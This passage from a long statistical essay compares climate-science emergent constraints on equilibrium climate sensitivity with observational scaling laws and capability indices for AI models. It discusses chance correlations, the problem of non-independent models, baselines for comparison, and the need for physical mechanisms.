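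Compute did nearly as well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks whose scores they averaged. They suggest that averaging over many tasks removes noise. Compute still did not fit the Phi models. Fitting compute within a single model family avoids differences between training recipes but leaves few data points. They tried this with two families that had at least five model sizes each. For each family, the prediction was accurate on one task and poor on another.

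The comparison slightly favors the components, because compute measures only how much arithmetic went into a model, and the table above shows how much that leaves out. Ruan and colleagues also chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, so the test scores influenced the method being tested. To guard against this, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 for testing on models that did not exist yet.

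Repeating the method doesn't require testing many models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* reports that 12 of the 47 models predicted the GSM8K results about as accurately as all 47 when they came from the model families that spread most usefully across the space of components. Randomly chosen models did much worse, even with 16 or more. Likewise, in the climate regression, a wide spread of predictor values makes the slope more certain.

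All of these models have long been superseded. Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2 came out in 2023, and strong models had already begun to reach the ceiling on HellaSwag and Winogrande when Ruan and colleagues wrote. They also tested only simple prompting methods and left methods that use much more computation when answering for later study. Developers have since made such methods standard in reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. The tests are evidence that the method worked on one generation of models, but the particular formulas are not useful for today's models.

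### Families with their own strengths

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original approach fits poorly and predicts weakly because it gives each family so many coefficients of its own. This objection applies to the link between compute and components, where every family has its own θ and ν. It applies less to the tests above, because those predictions came from a law with the same weights for every family.

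Their alternative builds on *Sloth* (2024), by a team with several of the same members, which predicted scores on many benchmarks from model size and training data through a few skills shared by all families. In the new framework, each model has a small set of hidden skills, which researchers cannot measure directly and must infer from scores. A skill has two parts:

skill = family effect + a × log(size) + b × log(training tokens) + d × log(size) × log(training tokens)

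The family effect is a bonus or penalty that all members of the family share, and a, b and d are the same for every family. The model's expected score on a benchmark is then

score = g + (1 − g) × logistic(weighted sum of skills + constant)

where the logistic function converts a logit back into an accuracy, and g is the score from pure guessing, for example 0.25 for questions with four options. Actual scores scatter around this value, by an amount that the fit estimates for each benchmark.

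Each family has one effect per skill, and these effects can be correlated. Principal component analysis requires its components to be uncorrelated, which simplifies the arithmetic, but there is little reason to require this of real skills. Cai and colleagues also tie each skill to a benchmark that measures only that skill, so that the skills can be interpreted.

They fitted the framework to 12 benchmarks from two versions of a public leaderboard for open models, with 285 models from 170 families. They chose four skills using a standard criterion that weighs goodness of fit against the number of coefficients. The skills were tied to benchmarks of competition maths, instruction following, common sense, and logical or linguistic reasoning. The reasoning effects had correlations above 0.5 with both maths and common sense. Maths skill depended more on training data (coefficient 0.77) than on model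 size (0.43), while common sense depended more on model size (0.84) than on training data (0.38). A single compute figure cannot represent this difference, because compute is calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which treats the two alike.

The main practical gain is that each forecast includes an uncertainty range, which forecasts from the earlier methods did not. Cai and colleagues held out about ten models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2, and predicted their scores with 95% intervals. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. They were narrow on most benchmarks and wide on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about stories), where scores did not rise cleanly with model size. As in the climate example, most of the width came from the scatter of individual scores and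 little from uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

Each held-out model had a smaller sibling in the data used for fitting, so the researchers already had evidence about its family's strengths. For a developer's first model with a new recipe, the framework can use only the general spread across families, so the interval should be much wider. Even the existing data contain little evidence about individual families, with an average of fewer than two models in each, partly because Cai and colleagues count a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families. The framework also requires each model's size and number of training tokens, which rules out most leading commercial models.

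### A single number for every model

The version in widest view today drops the families, the compute and all but one of the skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Its basic equation is

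logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 1 scores 5%, a model at 2.5 scores 82% and a model at 3 scores 95%. Above a capability of about 3, the benchmark cannot separate good models from better ones.

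Few models have taken every benchmark, so the fit relies on benchmarks that models have in common. Suppose one model took an easy and a medium benchmark, and a later one took the medium and a hard benchmark. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the two models are, so the easy and hard benchmarks can go on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values.

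The equation does not fix the scale, because its predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if they all double while the slopes halve. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. It now uses 41 benchmarks, requires at least four scores per model, and refits everything as results arrive, so a model's value can change slightly even without new tests of that model. Google DeepMind funded the original research and its staff took part, but Epoch AI owns the index.

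In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, o1 scored 142.7 that December, and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 (90% range 145.3 to 148.5). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 in November 2025, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

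An index value is hard to interpret until it is converted back into benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's conversion data, GPT-5 mini at a medium effort setting has an index of 142.0. It scored 78% on a mock version of a school maths competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

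*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that no existing measure guarantees that one more unit always means the same improvement in ability. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear in theory but accepts that the things people care about may not increase linearly with it. A regression from the index to another test can still work on any scale that orders the models sensibly, provided the researcher fits a curve of the right shape. The objection is more serious for claims about steady or accelerating progress, because stretching one part of the scale would bend a straight trend.

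Other researchers use the index as a general measure. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used it as its main scale. When the study checked its results with a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, which covered only 55% of the 18,574 papers, its first two findings kept the same direction.

A single number misses some differences between models, which appear in the residuals. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation had an average R² of 0.81. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, Claude models scored higher than their capability implied and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored above the prediction and several Claude models scored below it. Ruan and colleagues' second and third components, or Cai and colleagues' family effects, could in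 principle capture such differences. Ruan and colleagues reported that their method predicted better than compute when they used more than two components, so a forecaster who has only the index should expect larger errors on specialized tasks than their results suggest.

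## Searching many predictors and finding chance correlations

Researchers can search for better predictors of ECS by correlating it with each of the tens of thousands of present-day quantities in archives of climate model output. Some quantities will correlate with ECS by chance, and neither the fitted line nor the formula for its prediction error shows this. Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) ran such a search in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining* to find out how many of the resulting correlations could be due to chance.

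### 41,741 fields and 28 models

They took 48 variables from 28 CMIP5 models and calculated each variable's average, year-to-year variation and seasonal cycle size for a range of latitude bands, seasons and heights. This produced 41,741 quantities, which they call fields, each with one value per model. They correlated each field with the models' ECS values and counted the fields with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7.

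Caldwell and colleagues looked only at strong correlations because weak ones occur by chance so often that researchers can't pick out the real ones. But a single feature of today's climate with a correlation of 0.7 would account for about half of the variation in ECS between models, which they consider unlikely in such a complex system. A search limited to strong correlations may therefore miss most of the real relationships.

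To see how many strong correlations chance would produce, they replaced the 28 ECS values with random numbers, counted the strong correlations again, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept the fields unchanged so any similarity between fields would affect the real and random counts alike. The real ECS values had more strong correlations than 95% of the random lists. By the usual standard, at least some of the most strongly correlated fields seemed to be real predictors.

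### Copies among the fields and among the models

Caldwell and colleagues call this test naive and show where it fails. They first checked for near-copies among the fields. Temperatures at neighbouring heights in the tropics, for example, are almost the same field, so if one correlates with ECS by chance, the others do too. The researchers repeatedly found the most similar pair of fields and dropped one of the two at random. The number of strong correlations fell steadily but stayed significant compared with random lists, so duplicate fields had inflated the count but had not caused the false result.

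The cause was near-copies among the models. If two of the 28 models share most of their code, they have similar ECS values and similar values in most fields. Their dots almost coincide on most graphs of ECS against a field, so a field has to match only 27 separate dots to look like a good predictor. A random list gives the two models unrelated numbers, so a field has to match 28. Fewer dots are easier to match by chance, so the real ECS values will correlate strongly with more fields than the random lists do, even if no field is related to warming.

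The researchers showed this by removing the eight most closely related models and then adding random copies of the remaining 20. The copies did not change the number of strong correlations with ECS. When random numbers replaced the ECS values, the number of strong correlations kept falling as closely related models were added, because each one got its own random number as if it were independent. When the researchers removed related models from the original 28, the count for ECS stayed roughly constant for about the first four removals, so they estimated that the collection contained about 24 independent models. With 24 models, the count for ECS was roughly at the 95% threshold rather than above it.

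They then built a test that doesn't require anyone to decide which models are duplicates. They applied the mathematics of principal component analysis to the correlations between models instead of between benchmarks, which produced "meta-models", weighted mixtures of the original models that are uncorrelated with each other. They dropped the least important mixtures, because the collection contained fewer than 28 independent models, and used the same weights to calculate an ECS and a full set of fields for each remaining mixture. However many independent models they assumed, the number of strong correlations was below the 95% threshold from random data, so chance could explain all 41,741 relationships.

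The test is about how many strong correlations there are, so it cannot show that any particular field is unrelated to ECS. One real predictor among dozens of lucky ones would hardly change the count. Caldwell and colleagues accept this and offer their list of strong correlations, the best of which involve the Southern Ocean, as a source of ideas for physical study. They regard a simple significance test as sufficient when a physical explanation came first and prompted the test. When the correlation came first, they want a convincing explanation and evidence that the relationship holds in other collections of models. Their example of a failure is relative humidity over subtropical and monsoon regions, which predicted ECS well in CMIP3 but not in CMIP5. (Caldwell later helped to review 19 published constraints, checking their mechanisms.)

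### How many lucky finds to expect

A short calculation shows why four models make so much difference. If a predictor and ECS are unrelated, and both roughly follow a bell curve across n independent models, a standard test converts their correlation r into

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

For r = 0.7, t is 5.0 with 28 models and 4.6 with 24. Tables of the t distribution give the probability of a t at least that large, positive or negative, arising by chance. Multiplying that probability by 41,741 gives the expected number of chance correlations at least this strong.

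| Independent models | Chance that one unrelated field passes 0.7 | Lucky finds expected among 41,741 fields |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 24 | 14 in 100,000 | 6 |
| 20 | 59 in 100,000 | 25 |
| 14 | 530 in 100,000 | 220 |

The last row shows what we would get if the 28 models were 14 pairs of identical models. In practice, nobody knows which row applies, because models are partly related. Some share an ocean component, for example, and others a cloud formula. Without knowing whether there are 24 independent models or 20, a researcher cannot tell whether 20 strong correlations are surprising.

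Related fields leave the average number of strong chance correlations unchanged but make the number in any one search much less predictable. Suppose the fields came in groups of 100 near-copies, with 28 independent models. The average would still be about 1.4, but about 986 searches in every 1,000 would find no strong correlations and the other 14 would find about 100 each. A researcher who found 100 could not tell from the number alone whether they were 100 pieces of evidence or one coincidence.

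The same formula shows how much searching raises the correlation needed. With 28 independent models, a researcher who chose one predictor in advance needs a correlation of about 0.37 to pass the usual 5% test. A researcher who takes the best of 41,741 independent fields needs about 0.78 to keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%. A correlation of 0.68, typical of published constraints on ECS, is therefore good evidence if the predictor was chosen in advance but unremarkable if it was the best result of that search.

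Williamson and colleagues still see a use for searching, because some emergent constraints may be as hard to guess as the real links meteorologists have found between weather in distant places, such as the effects of El Niño. But their loose estimate that about one in ten relationships found at 90% confidence would be invalid is too optimistic. If 10 of 1,000 candidate fields are real predictors and all 10 pass the test, a tenth of the other 990 will pass too, so 99 of the 109 relationships found will be false.

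They also warn about searches that aren't reported as searches. A researcher who studies rainfall over several timescales, such as bursts, seasons or decades, and publishes only the strongest correlation has also searched, although readers see only one result. Williamson and colleagues mention a proposal to enlarge the unexplained variance of every constraint by some factor, which the user has to choose because there is usually no record of how many alternatives the researcher tried.

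### Choices in a benchmark regression

AI researchers have fewer predictors to search, but even a small table of scores allows many analyses. The eight benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used can form 255 sets of predictors. Using one to four principal components, where a set is large enough, gives 884 possible analyses, and a choice of two curve shapes and three cutoffs between weaker and stronger models raises that to 5,304. Most would give similar predictions, so they are far from independent. But someone who tried many of them and reported the best would make the method look more accurate than it is.

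Ruan and colleagues reported many of their alternatives.

| Choice | Main setting | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | Eight benchmarks | Left out GSM8K when the target was arithmetic or GSM8K itself |
| Number of components | Three | One, two and four |
| How to extract components | Principal component analysis | A method that allows only non-negative weights, which they examined for ease of interpretation |
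| Curve | S-shaped, with an adjustable floor | Nothing |
| Cutoff | Compute of the smallest Llama 2 | A quarter of that for arithmetic; held-out shares from 60% to 5%; a split by accuracy |
| Target tasks | Four "emergent" tasks, two agent benchmarks and GSM8K | Three more "emergent" tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and a newer leaderboard |

Some of these choices counted against their method, such as the harder set-up for the arithmetic tasks. The effect of their choices on the newer leaderboard is less clear. They kept three of its benchmarks, with a separate compute cutoff for each, and left out one because it was too easy to predict from the old benchmarks and two because no open model did well enough on them. These are sensible reasons, but one of the last two was MuSR, where the later framework with family effects had to give wide ranges. The remaining benchmarks may therefore make the method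 look slightly better than it is. They also published the fitted formulas in advance, which is a much stronger safeguard because it rules out all later choices at once.

A plan made in advance can still leave important choices open. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One was that removing the effect of release date would cut the share of common variation explained by the largest factor by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, so Zhu reported that the hypothesis failed. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per effort setting, the share fell by 24.1 points, which clearly passes. The 95% range for the first figure ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so there were too few data to settle the question. The plan also left open the prediction method, which determines whether several factors predict better than a single index. Zhu reported results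 for every method, but a less careful author could have published only the one that looked best.

### How many language models are independent?

The 77 base models in the study by Ruan and colleagues come from 21 families, whose members usually share training data and a recipe. If a family has some strength that the benchmarks don't measure, all its members will lie on the same side of the curve, as the Gemini models did on GeoBench.

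Survey researchers have a rule of thumb for grouped data:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of cases, m is the average group size and ρ is how strongly the errors within a group correlate. With 77 models in families of 3.7 on average, a ρ of 0.2 gives about 50 effective cases, 0.5 gives 33, and 1 gives 21. Nobody has published ρ for this table, and it probably differs between target tasks. Models in a family are more useful than copies of a climate model, because their different sizes spread them along the horizontal axis and help to fix the slope.

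Model families also affect the test on stronger models. Of the 47 weaker models used for fitting, 16 come from two families, Pythia and OPT. Of the 30 stronger models held out, 17 belong to the same family as a smaller model among the 47. Another four are CodeLlama models, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. At most nine of the held-out models therefore come from training recipes that were new to the fit. This is a fair test of predicting the next size up in a known family, but it is weaker evidence about how well the fit would predict a new developer's first model.

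The problem is worse for models that developers have tuned after their initial training. Of the 27 instruction-tuned models in the agent tests, 17 are versions of Meta's Llama or Llama 2. Larger collections aren't necessarily more varied. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) added many popular open models to an existing leaderboard, and 143 of them belong to one Mistral model's family, 124 to one Qwen model's and 100 to one Llama model's. A regression that treated these 367 models as independent would give error bars that are far too narrow.

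### Better than what?

Caldwell and colleagues compared their correlations with what unrelated data would produce. That standard is sensible in climate science, because most features of today's climate have little to do with ECS. Nearly all AI benchmarks, however, correlate with each other, partly because larger and newer models tend to do better at most things, so the standard is far too easy for them to meet. Zhu found positive correlations between every pair of the twelve benchmarks on the leaderboard, averaging 0.79. With 96 model configurations, a correlation of about 0.2 is already statistically significant by the usual test, so almost any benchmark would be a significant predictor of almost any other.

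*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reaches the same conclusion about its own capability score. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models and 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504, but the paper says that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks". Too few models share the same benchmarks for a more demanding check of what the single score leaves out.

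A more useful test is whether a predictor beats one that a forecaster could easily get, such as the release date or a plain average of benchmark scores. Zhu made this comparison when predicting each economic benchmark from the others. The table shows how much of the variation each set of predictors explained in configurations left out of the fit.

| Predictors | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
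| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 80% |

Release timing and scale alone explained as much as a correlation of 0.68 would, which would be publishable in climate science as a constraint on ECS. Adding the average score helped a lot. The three factors added much less, removing about a sixth of the remaining error, and this gain disappeared with decision trees. Reporting only the 81% would make the three factors look much more useful than they are. Zhu's test groups also mixed older and newer models, so these figures describe how well the method fills in missing scores, which is easier than forecasting.

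*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested forecasts against a baseline. Four methods predicted models' performance on harder questions using only transcripts (full records of a model's work) of questions the models had answered correctly. The baseline assumed that each new model would be as capable as the average model of the previous half-year. Three of the four methods were not significantly better than this. The fourth, in which a language model compares pairs of transcripts, cut the squared error by a factor of five for models from late 2025 and early 2026. But when the researchers repeated the test on maths and science in earlier periods as well, this method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases. A trend line would have been harder to beat, because the baseline assumes no progress.

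The evidence for observational scaling laws lacks some of these comparisons. Ruan and colleagues used training compute and model size as baselines, but not release date or a plain average of scores. Their one-component version is close to a plain average, and three components usually predicted better than one, which suggests that the extra components help. Kearns also used scaling laws as the baseline and reported that a model combining size with several capabilities was more accurate on benchmarks not used for fitting. The close fit between METR's time horizon and the pooled score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is hard to judge for a similar reason. Both have risen over time, so release date would probably also fit well, and the R² does not measure how much better the pooled score is.

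Chance correlations can also arise in AI when the baseline is a general score. Suppose evaluators have measured a capability that is expensive to test in 14 independent models, and a researcher wants to know which of 40 benchmarks help predict it. The researcher first fits the general score, then looks for benchmarks that correlate with the remaining errors. If none of them really helps, each still has about a 0.8% chance of a correlation above 0.7 with those errors. Across 40 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such correlation is about one in four, and it would be higher if some of the 14 models were closely related. The chance correlation would look like a discovery about which skills the capability depends on. The researcher could check it on models released later, provided those models played no part in choosing the benchmark.

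## Requiring a mechanism before trusting a correlation

A new generation of climate models appears only every several years, and its models inherit much of their code from the previous one. Climate scientists therefore also require a physical explanation of why a proposed constraint's predictor should be linked to its target.

### From potential to confirmed

Formal significance tests can't account for the weak correlations that researchers found but never published. For this reason, Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, agree with Klein and Hall's 2015 review that researchers should give up these tests and rely on a convincing physical explanation.

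In 2019 Hall and colleagues described the stages a constraint should pass through. As Williamson and colleagues summarize them, researchers first assume that a correlation is a coincidence. It becomes a potential constraint when someone can give a plausible reason for it, and a confirmed one when researchers understand the process in detail, ideally down to its equations. Hall and colleagues also want researchers to find the relationship in models that weren't used to discover it.

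The snow albedo constraint is the best established, with a well-understood mechanism and a relationship that reappeared in CMIP5 and CMIP6. Constraints on ECS are harder to explain because many processes contribute to it. A constraint on a single feedback is easier to explain, but if that feedback is minor, the constraint barely narrows the range of ECS.

Researchers who strictly require a mechanism can also discard real relationships. Modelling centres save only part of their output, which may not include the data needed to trace the mechanism. Williamson and colleagues advise keeping these relationships as candidate constraints and asking the centres for the missing data.

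They also recommend changing one uncertain parameter in one climate model and rerunning it. If the parameter has nothing to do with the proposed mechanism, the model's target value should stay the same. If it is part of the mechanism, an extreme value should move the model's point on the plot towards the edge of the relationship. Few centres have the computing time for this, and the results don't always carry over to other models. For example, one type of cloud feedback was highly correlated with climate sensitivity across versions of a single British model, but not across models from different centres.

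### Nineteen constraints under inspection

Caldwell and colleagues collected 19 published constraints on ECS and asked whether each correlation came from the process that its proposers had named. They started from ECS = −F/λ and split λ, the net feedback, into separate processes. For a model that differs from the average by F′ in heating and by λ′ᵢ in feedback i,

ECS ≈ −F̄/λ̄ − F′/λ̄ + (F̄/λ̄²) × Σ λ′ᵢ

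where a bar marks the average over the models. With the round values used earlier (F̄ = 3.6 and λ̄ = −1.2, for an ECS of 3 K), extra heating of 0.2 watts per square metre adds about 0.17 K, and a cloud feedback that is stronger by 0.2 adds about 0.5 K. (The exact formula gives 0.6 K, so the approximation is rougher for large differences.)

Each term after the first is the contribution of one process to a model's departure from the average. If Tⱼ stands for the contribution of process j, the correlation between a predictor X and ECS splits into a sum:

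corr(X, ECS) = Σ [σ(Tⱼ) / σ(ECS)] × corr(X, Tⱼ)

Here σ is the standard deviation across models, so the ratio in brackets is a weight for how much a process varies relative to ECS. In CMIP5 the weight is 1.22 for clouds, 0.62 for the heating from CO2 and 0.32 for the albedo of snow and ice. The cloud weight can exceed 1 because other processes partly offset the clouds. The same arithmetic works for each grid box, so Caldwell and colleagues could also map where a correlation came from.

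The table gives the result for three constraints in CMIP5. The signs are set so that a positive number supports the proposed relationship.

| Predictor | From clouds | From CO2 heating | From everything else | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of low-cloud reflection to sea temperature | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Large-scale mixing in the lower atmosphere (D) | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
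| Latitude where the dry subtropical belt ends in the south | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Brient and Schneider's low-cloud reflection constraint passed. Its explanation involves low clouds over tropical oceans, and its correlation does come mainly from the sunlight that clouds reflect. The geographic pattern fits the explanation less well. The subtropical eastern oceans contribute more than they do for other constraints, as the explanation implies, but regions of rising air near the equator also contribute an unexpectedly large share.

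The energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere failed as an emergent constraint on ECS. Trenberth and Fasullo (2010) had found a correlation of −0.73 between the two in 13 CMIP3 models. They reasoned that models with too little cloud over the Southern Ocean today have room to gain cloud in a warmer climate, which lowers their ECS. In 27 CMIP5 models, Caldwell and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.22. Grise and colleagues had already found that the CMIP3 correlation came as much from subtropical clouds as from the Southern Ocean. The two regions varied together only in models whose subtropical clouds are too bright, apparently as a side effect of tuning (adjusting parameters until a model matches observations).

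| Verdict | Constraints | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credible (4) | Low-cloud reflection; seasonal response of low cloud to sea temperature; shallowness of tropical low clouds; D | Most of the correlation comes from the proposed process |
| Not credible (6) | Seasonal cycle of temperature; Southern Hemisphere energy balance; humidity in a dry and in a moist tropical zone (two constraints); small-scale mixing (S); the sum of S and D | The correlation changes with the set of models, or comes from another process |
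| No testable explanation (6) | Two measures of the cloud contrast between warm and cold regions; two measures of error in simulated clouds; error in simulated humidity; excess rain in the south-east Pacific | Nobody has proposed a mechanism clear enough to check |
| Uncertain (3) | Edge of the subtropical belt; year-to-year response of subtropical low cloud to sea temperature; variability of global temperature | The evidence is mixed, or the test doesn't apply |

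Sherwood and colleagues' mixing index is the sum of two parts, S and D. D passes, but in CMIP5 the correlation for S comes mainly through processes other than low clouds, so both S and the full index fail. Unfortunately, D is harder than S to measure on the real Earth.

Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it. Clouds have such a large weight that almost any predictor strongly correlated with ECS will get most of that correlation from clouds, even if it is a coincidence. Caldwell and colleagues found that the same regions dominated the maps for all the constraints. The test can therefore show that a proposed process is wrong, but it has little power to distinguish a true explanation based on low clouds from a coincidental correlation.

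The verdicts also rest on few models. Caldwell and colleagues left out CMIP5 models in which the feedback calculation had an error of 15% or more. Restoring those models hardly changed 17 of the 19 correlations, but the correlation for the year-to-year response of subtropical cloud weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and the one for cloud shallowness rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Cloud shallowness is one of the four credible constraints, so at least one of the favorable verdicts depends on which models are included.

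All four credible constraints imply an ECS above the CMIP5 average, but they are not four independent pieces of evidence for a high value, because all of them concern tropical low clouds and two share nearly the same mechanism.

### A constraint built from theory

In *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018) first used a very simple climate model to derive a formula for a predictor that should be proportional to ECS, then checked it against CMIP5.

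The simple model treats the surface of the planet as one box that stores heat. If T is the departure of its temperature from normal,

C × dT/dt = Q(t) − λT

where C is the heat capacity of the box and Q is any disturbance to its heating. Here λ is a positive number for the heat that the planet sheds per degree, because the minus sign is already in the equation. If doubled CO2 adds a constant heating Q₂, the temperature settles where the two terms on the right cancel, so ECS = Q₂/λ.

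Weather also disturbs the heating at random, with a strength σ_Q. When λ is small, the planet sheds extra heat slowly, so random disturbances push the temperature further from normal and one warm year is more likely to follow another. Both effects can be measured from a temperature record. The first is σ_T, the standard deviation of yearly temperatures, and the second is α, the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. If τ = C/λ is the recovery time of the box in years, the equation gives

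σ_T² = σ_Q² / (2λ²τ) and α = e^(−1/τ)

The formula for α gives τ = −1/ln α. Substituting this into the formula for σ_T² and solving for 1/λ removes the unknown heat capacity:

ECS = √2 × (Q₂/σ_Q) × Ψ, where Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α)

Suppose yearly temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.1 K. Then Ψ is 0.12 if α = 0.5 and 0.17 if α = 0.7, and the larger Ψ implies an ECS about 39% higher.

Nobody can observe Q₂/σ_Q on the real Earth, so Cox and colleagues estimated it from climate models. The ratio had almost no correlation with ECS across the models (−0.02), so they could use the slope of a line fitted to Ψ and ECS as their estimate. Ψ and ECS had a correlation of 0.77 across 16 CMIP5 models. Combined with the observed temperature record, the line gave an ECS somewhat below the CMIP5 average.

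Three groups published criticisms in *Nature*. Rypdal and colleagues questioned the single-box model, since Ψ mostly reflects fast surface changes while the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. Po-Chedley and colleagues argued that the constraint reflects the climate's response to outside influences, not its own variability. Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira questioned the assumptions behind the method.

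Two of the constraint's three proposers answered the objection about the single box in a longer paper, Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018), *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*. They added a second box for the deep ocean, which takes heat from the surface at a rate γ per degree of temperature difference. With values typical of CMIP5 models, the surface recovers in about 4 years and the deep ocean in about 250. Yearly variations hardly involve the slower process, so the formula keeps its form with one extra factor:

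ECS ≈ √2 × Q₂ / (σ_Q × a) × Ψ, where a ≈ λ / (λ + γ)

The factor a is the share of the eventual warming that arrives quickly, typically about 0.6. It contains λ, the unknown that the constraint is meant to estimate, so Ψ and ECS are no longer exactly proportional. With round values of λ = 1.2 and γ = 0.8, lowering λ to 0.8 raises ECS by half but Ψ by only a quarter, because a warm surface still loses heat to the deep ocean. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse point out that a varies by only about 13% between CMIP5 models. Across those models, the whole factor in front of Ψ has a correlation of only 0.03 with ECS, so a straight line is still a good approximation.

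In a third model, heat spreads gradually down through a continuous ocean. The relationship was again close to linear for recovery times of 10 to 60 years, the range that fits CMIP5 models. Of the three simple models, only this one reproduced the observed balance of fast and slow temperature variations. But it gives an infinite variance unless the researcher sets a shortest time to consider, here about a minute.

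To answer the objection about outside influences, the researchers used control runs, in which greenhouse gases and volcanic activity do not change. The correlation between Ψ and ECS was still 0.68. The line was steeper than in the historical runs, as the formula predicts when disturbances are weaker, and the two slopes nearly matched after they divided Ψ by an estimate of the disturbances. This is good evidence that outside influences do not create the relationship, but it also confirms that they change its slope. An estimate for the real Earth therefore depends on the models having roughly the right disturbances.

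The theory is a defense against the charge that Cox and colleagues searched for a predictor that happened to correlate with ECS. Their result still depends on the model population, because the relationship is linear only if *a* and the disturbances vary little with ECS.

Caldwell and colleagues classed the constraint as uncertain because its explanation involves no particular feedback or region they could check. They found that its correlation with ECS comes mostly from clouds. Across 13 models, Ψ also correlated at about 0.8 with the seasonal response of low cloud, one of the four credible predictors. Yet the cloud predictor implies a high ECS for the real Earth, while Ψ implies a lower one. Williamson and colleagues suggest that such disagreements may come from errors in the observations, or from the Earth behaving differently from the models.

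### Testing skill on unseen data

It is easy to find a physical explanation for a correlation after seeing it. In *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025) argue that many correlations in a system as interconnected as the climate will be at least partly explainable. Researchers who keep the best-performing relationships will therefore still overfit, even if each one has a plausible mechanism. Nowack and Watson-Parris want each relationship tested on data not used to fit it, in addition to the physical argument.

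An ordinary emergent constraint is hard to test this way because each climate model supplies only one dot. Nowack and Watson-Parris recommend controlling-factor analysis, which learns a relationship inside each model instead:

1. Researchers use physical knowledge to choose factors that control the target. For clouds, these include surface temperature and the stability of the air above it.
2. For each climate model, they fit a function from the factors to the target, using only the simulated past. Monthly data provide far more points than a few dozen models do.
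3. They check the function on past years that they left out, then on the same model's simulation with quadrupled CO2.
4. They fit the same kind of function to real observations and apply it to each model's projected changes in the factors.

Ceppi and Nowack (2021) did this for the global cloud feedback. They predicted the clouds at each location from temperature and stability over a surrounding area of 105 degrees of longitude by 55 of latitude. Across 52 models, the predicted and simulated feedbacks had a correlation of 0.87. They fitted the functions only to each model's past, so this correlation measures how well the functions predict, whereas the 0.77 for Ψ measures how well a line fits the same models it was fitted to.

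Physical knowledge still mattered in a similar study of water vapour in the stratosphere. Functions trained on the past increasingly underestimated the response to quadrupled CO2. Predicting the logarithm of the water vapour fixed this, because the amount air can hold grows roughly exponentially with temperature.

The check on the future uses simulations, so it would miss a process absent from every model, as Nowack and Watson-Parris acknowledge. The method also corrects only how clouds respond to the factors, not the models' projections of how those factors will change. Researchers still have to choose which factors to include, and Ceppi and Nowack used five to explain past variations but only two for the final constraint. Nowack is an author of both examples and of the article recommending the method, so tests by other groups would carry more weight.

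### What would count as a mechanism in AI?

The fitted weights are the closest thing to an explanation in an observational scaling law. For example, the agent fits by Ruan and colleagues put a large weight on HumanEval, which suggests that coding skill makes a model a better agent. By the climate scientists' standard, this would be a potential constraint. The explanation came after the fit, and the same method gave a language test by far the largest weight for predicting subtraction. When benchmarks are as closely correlated as those on Zhu's leaderboard, a regression has little basis for separating their contributions.

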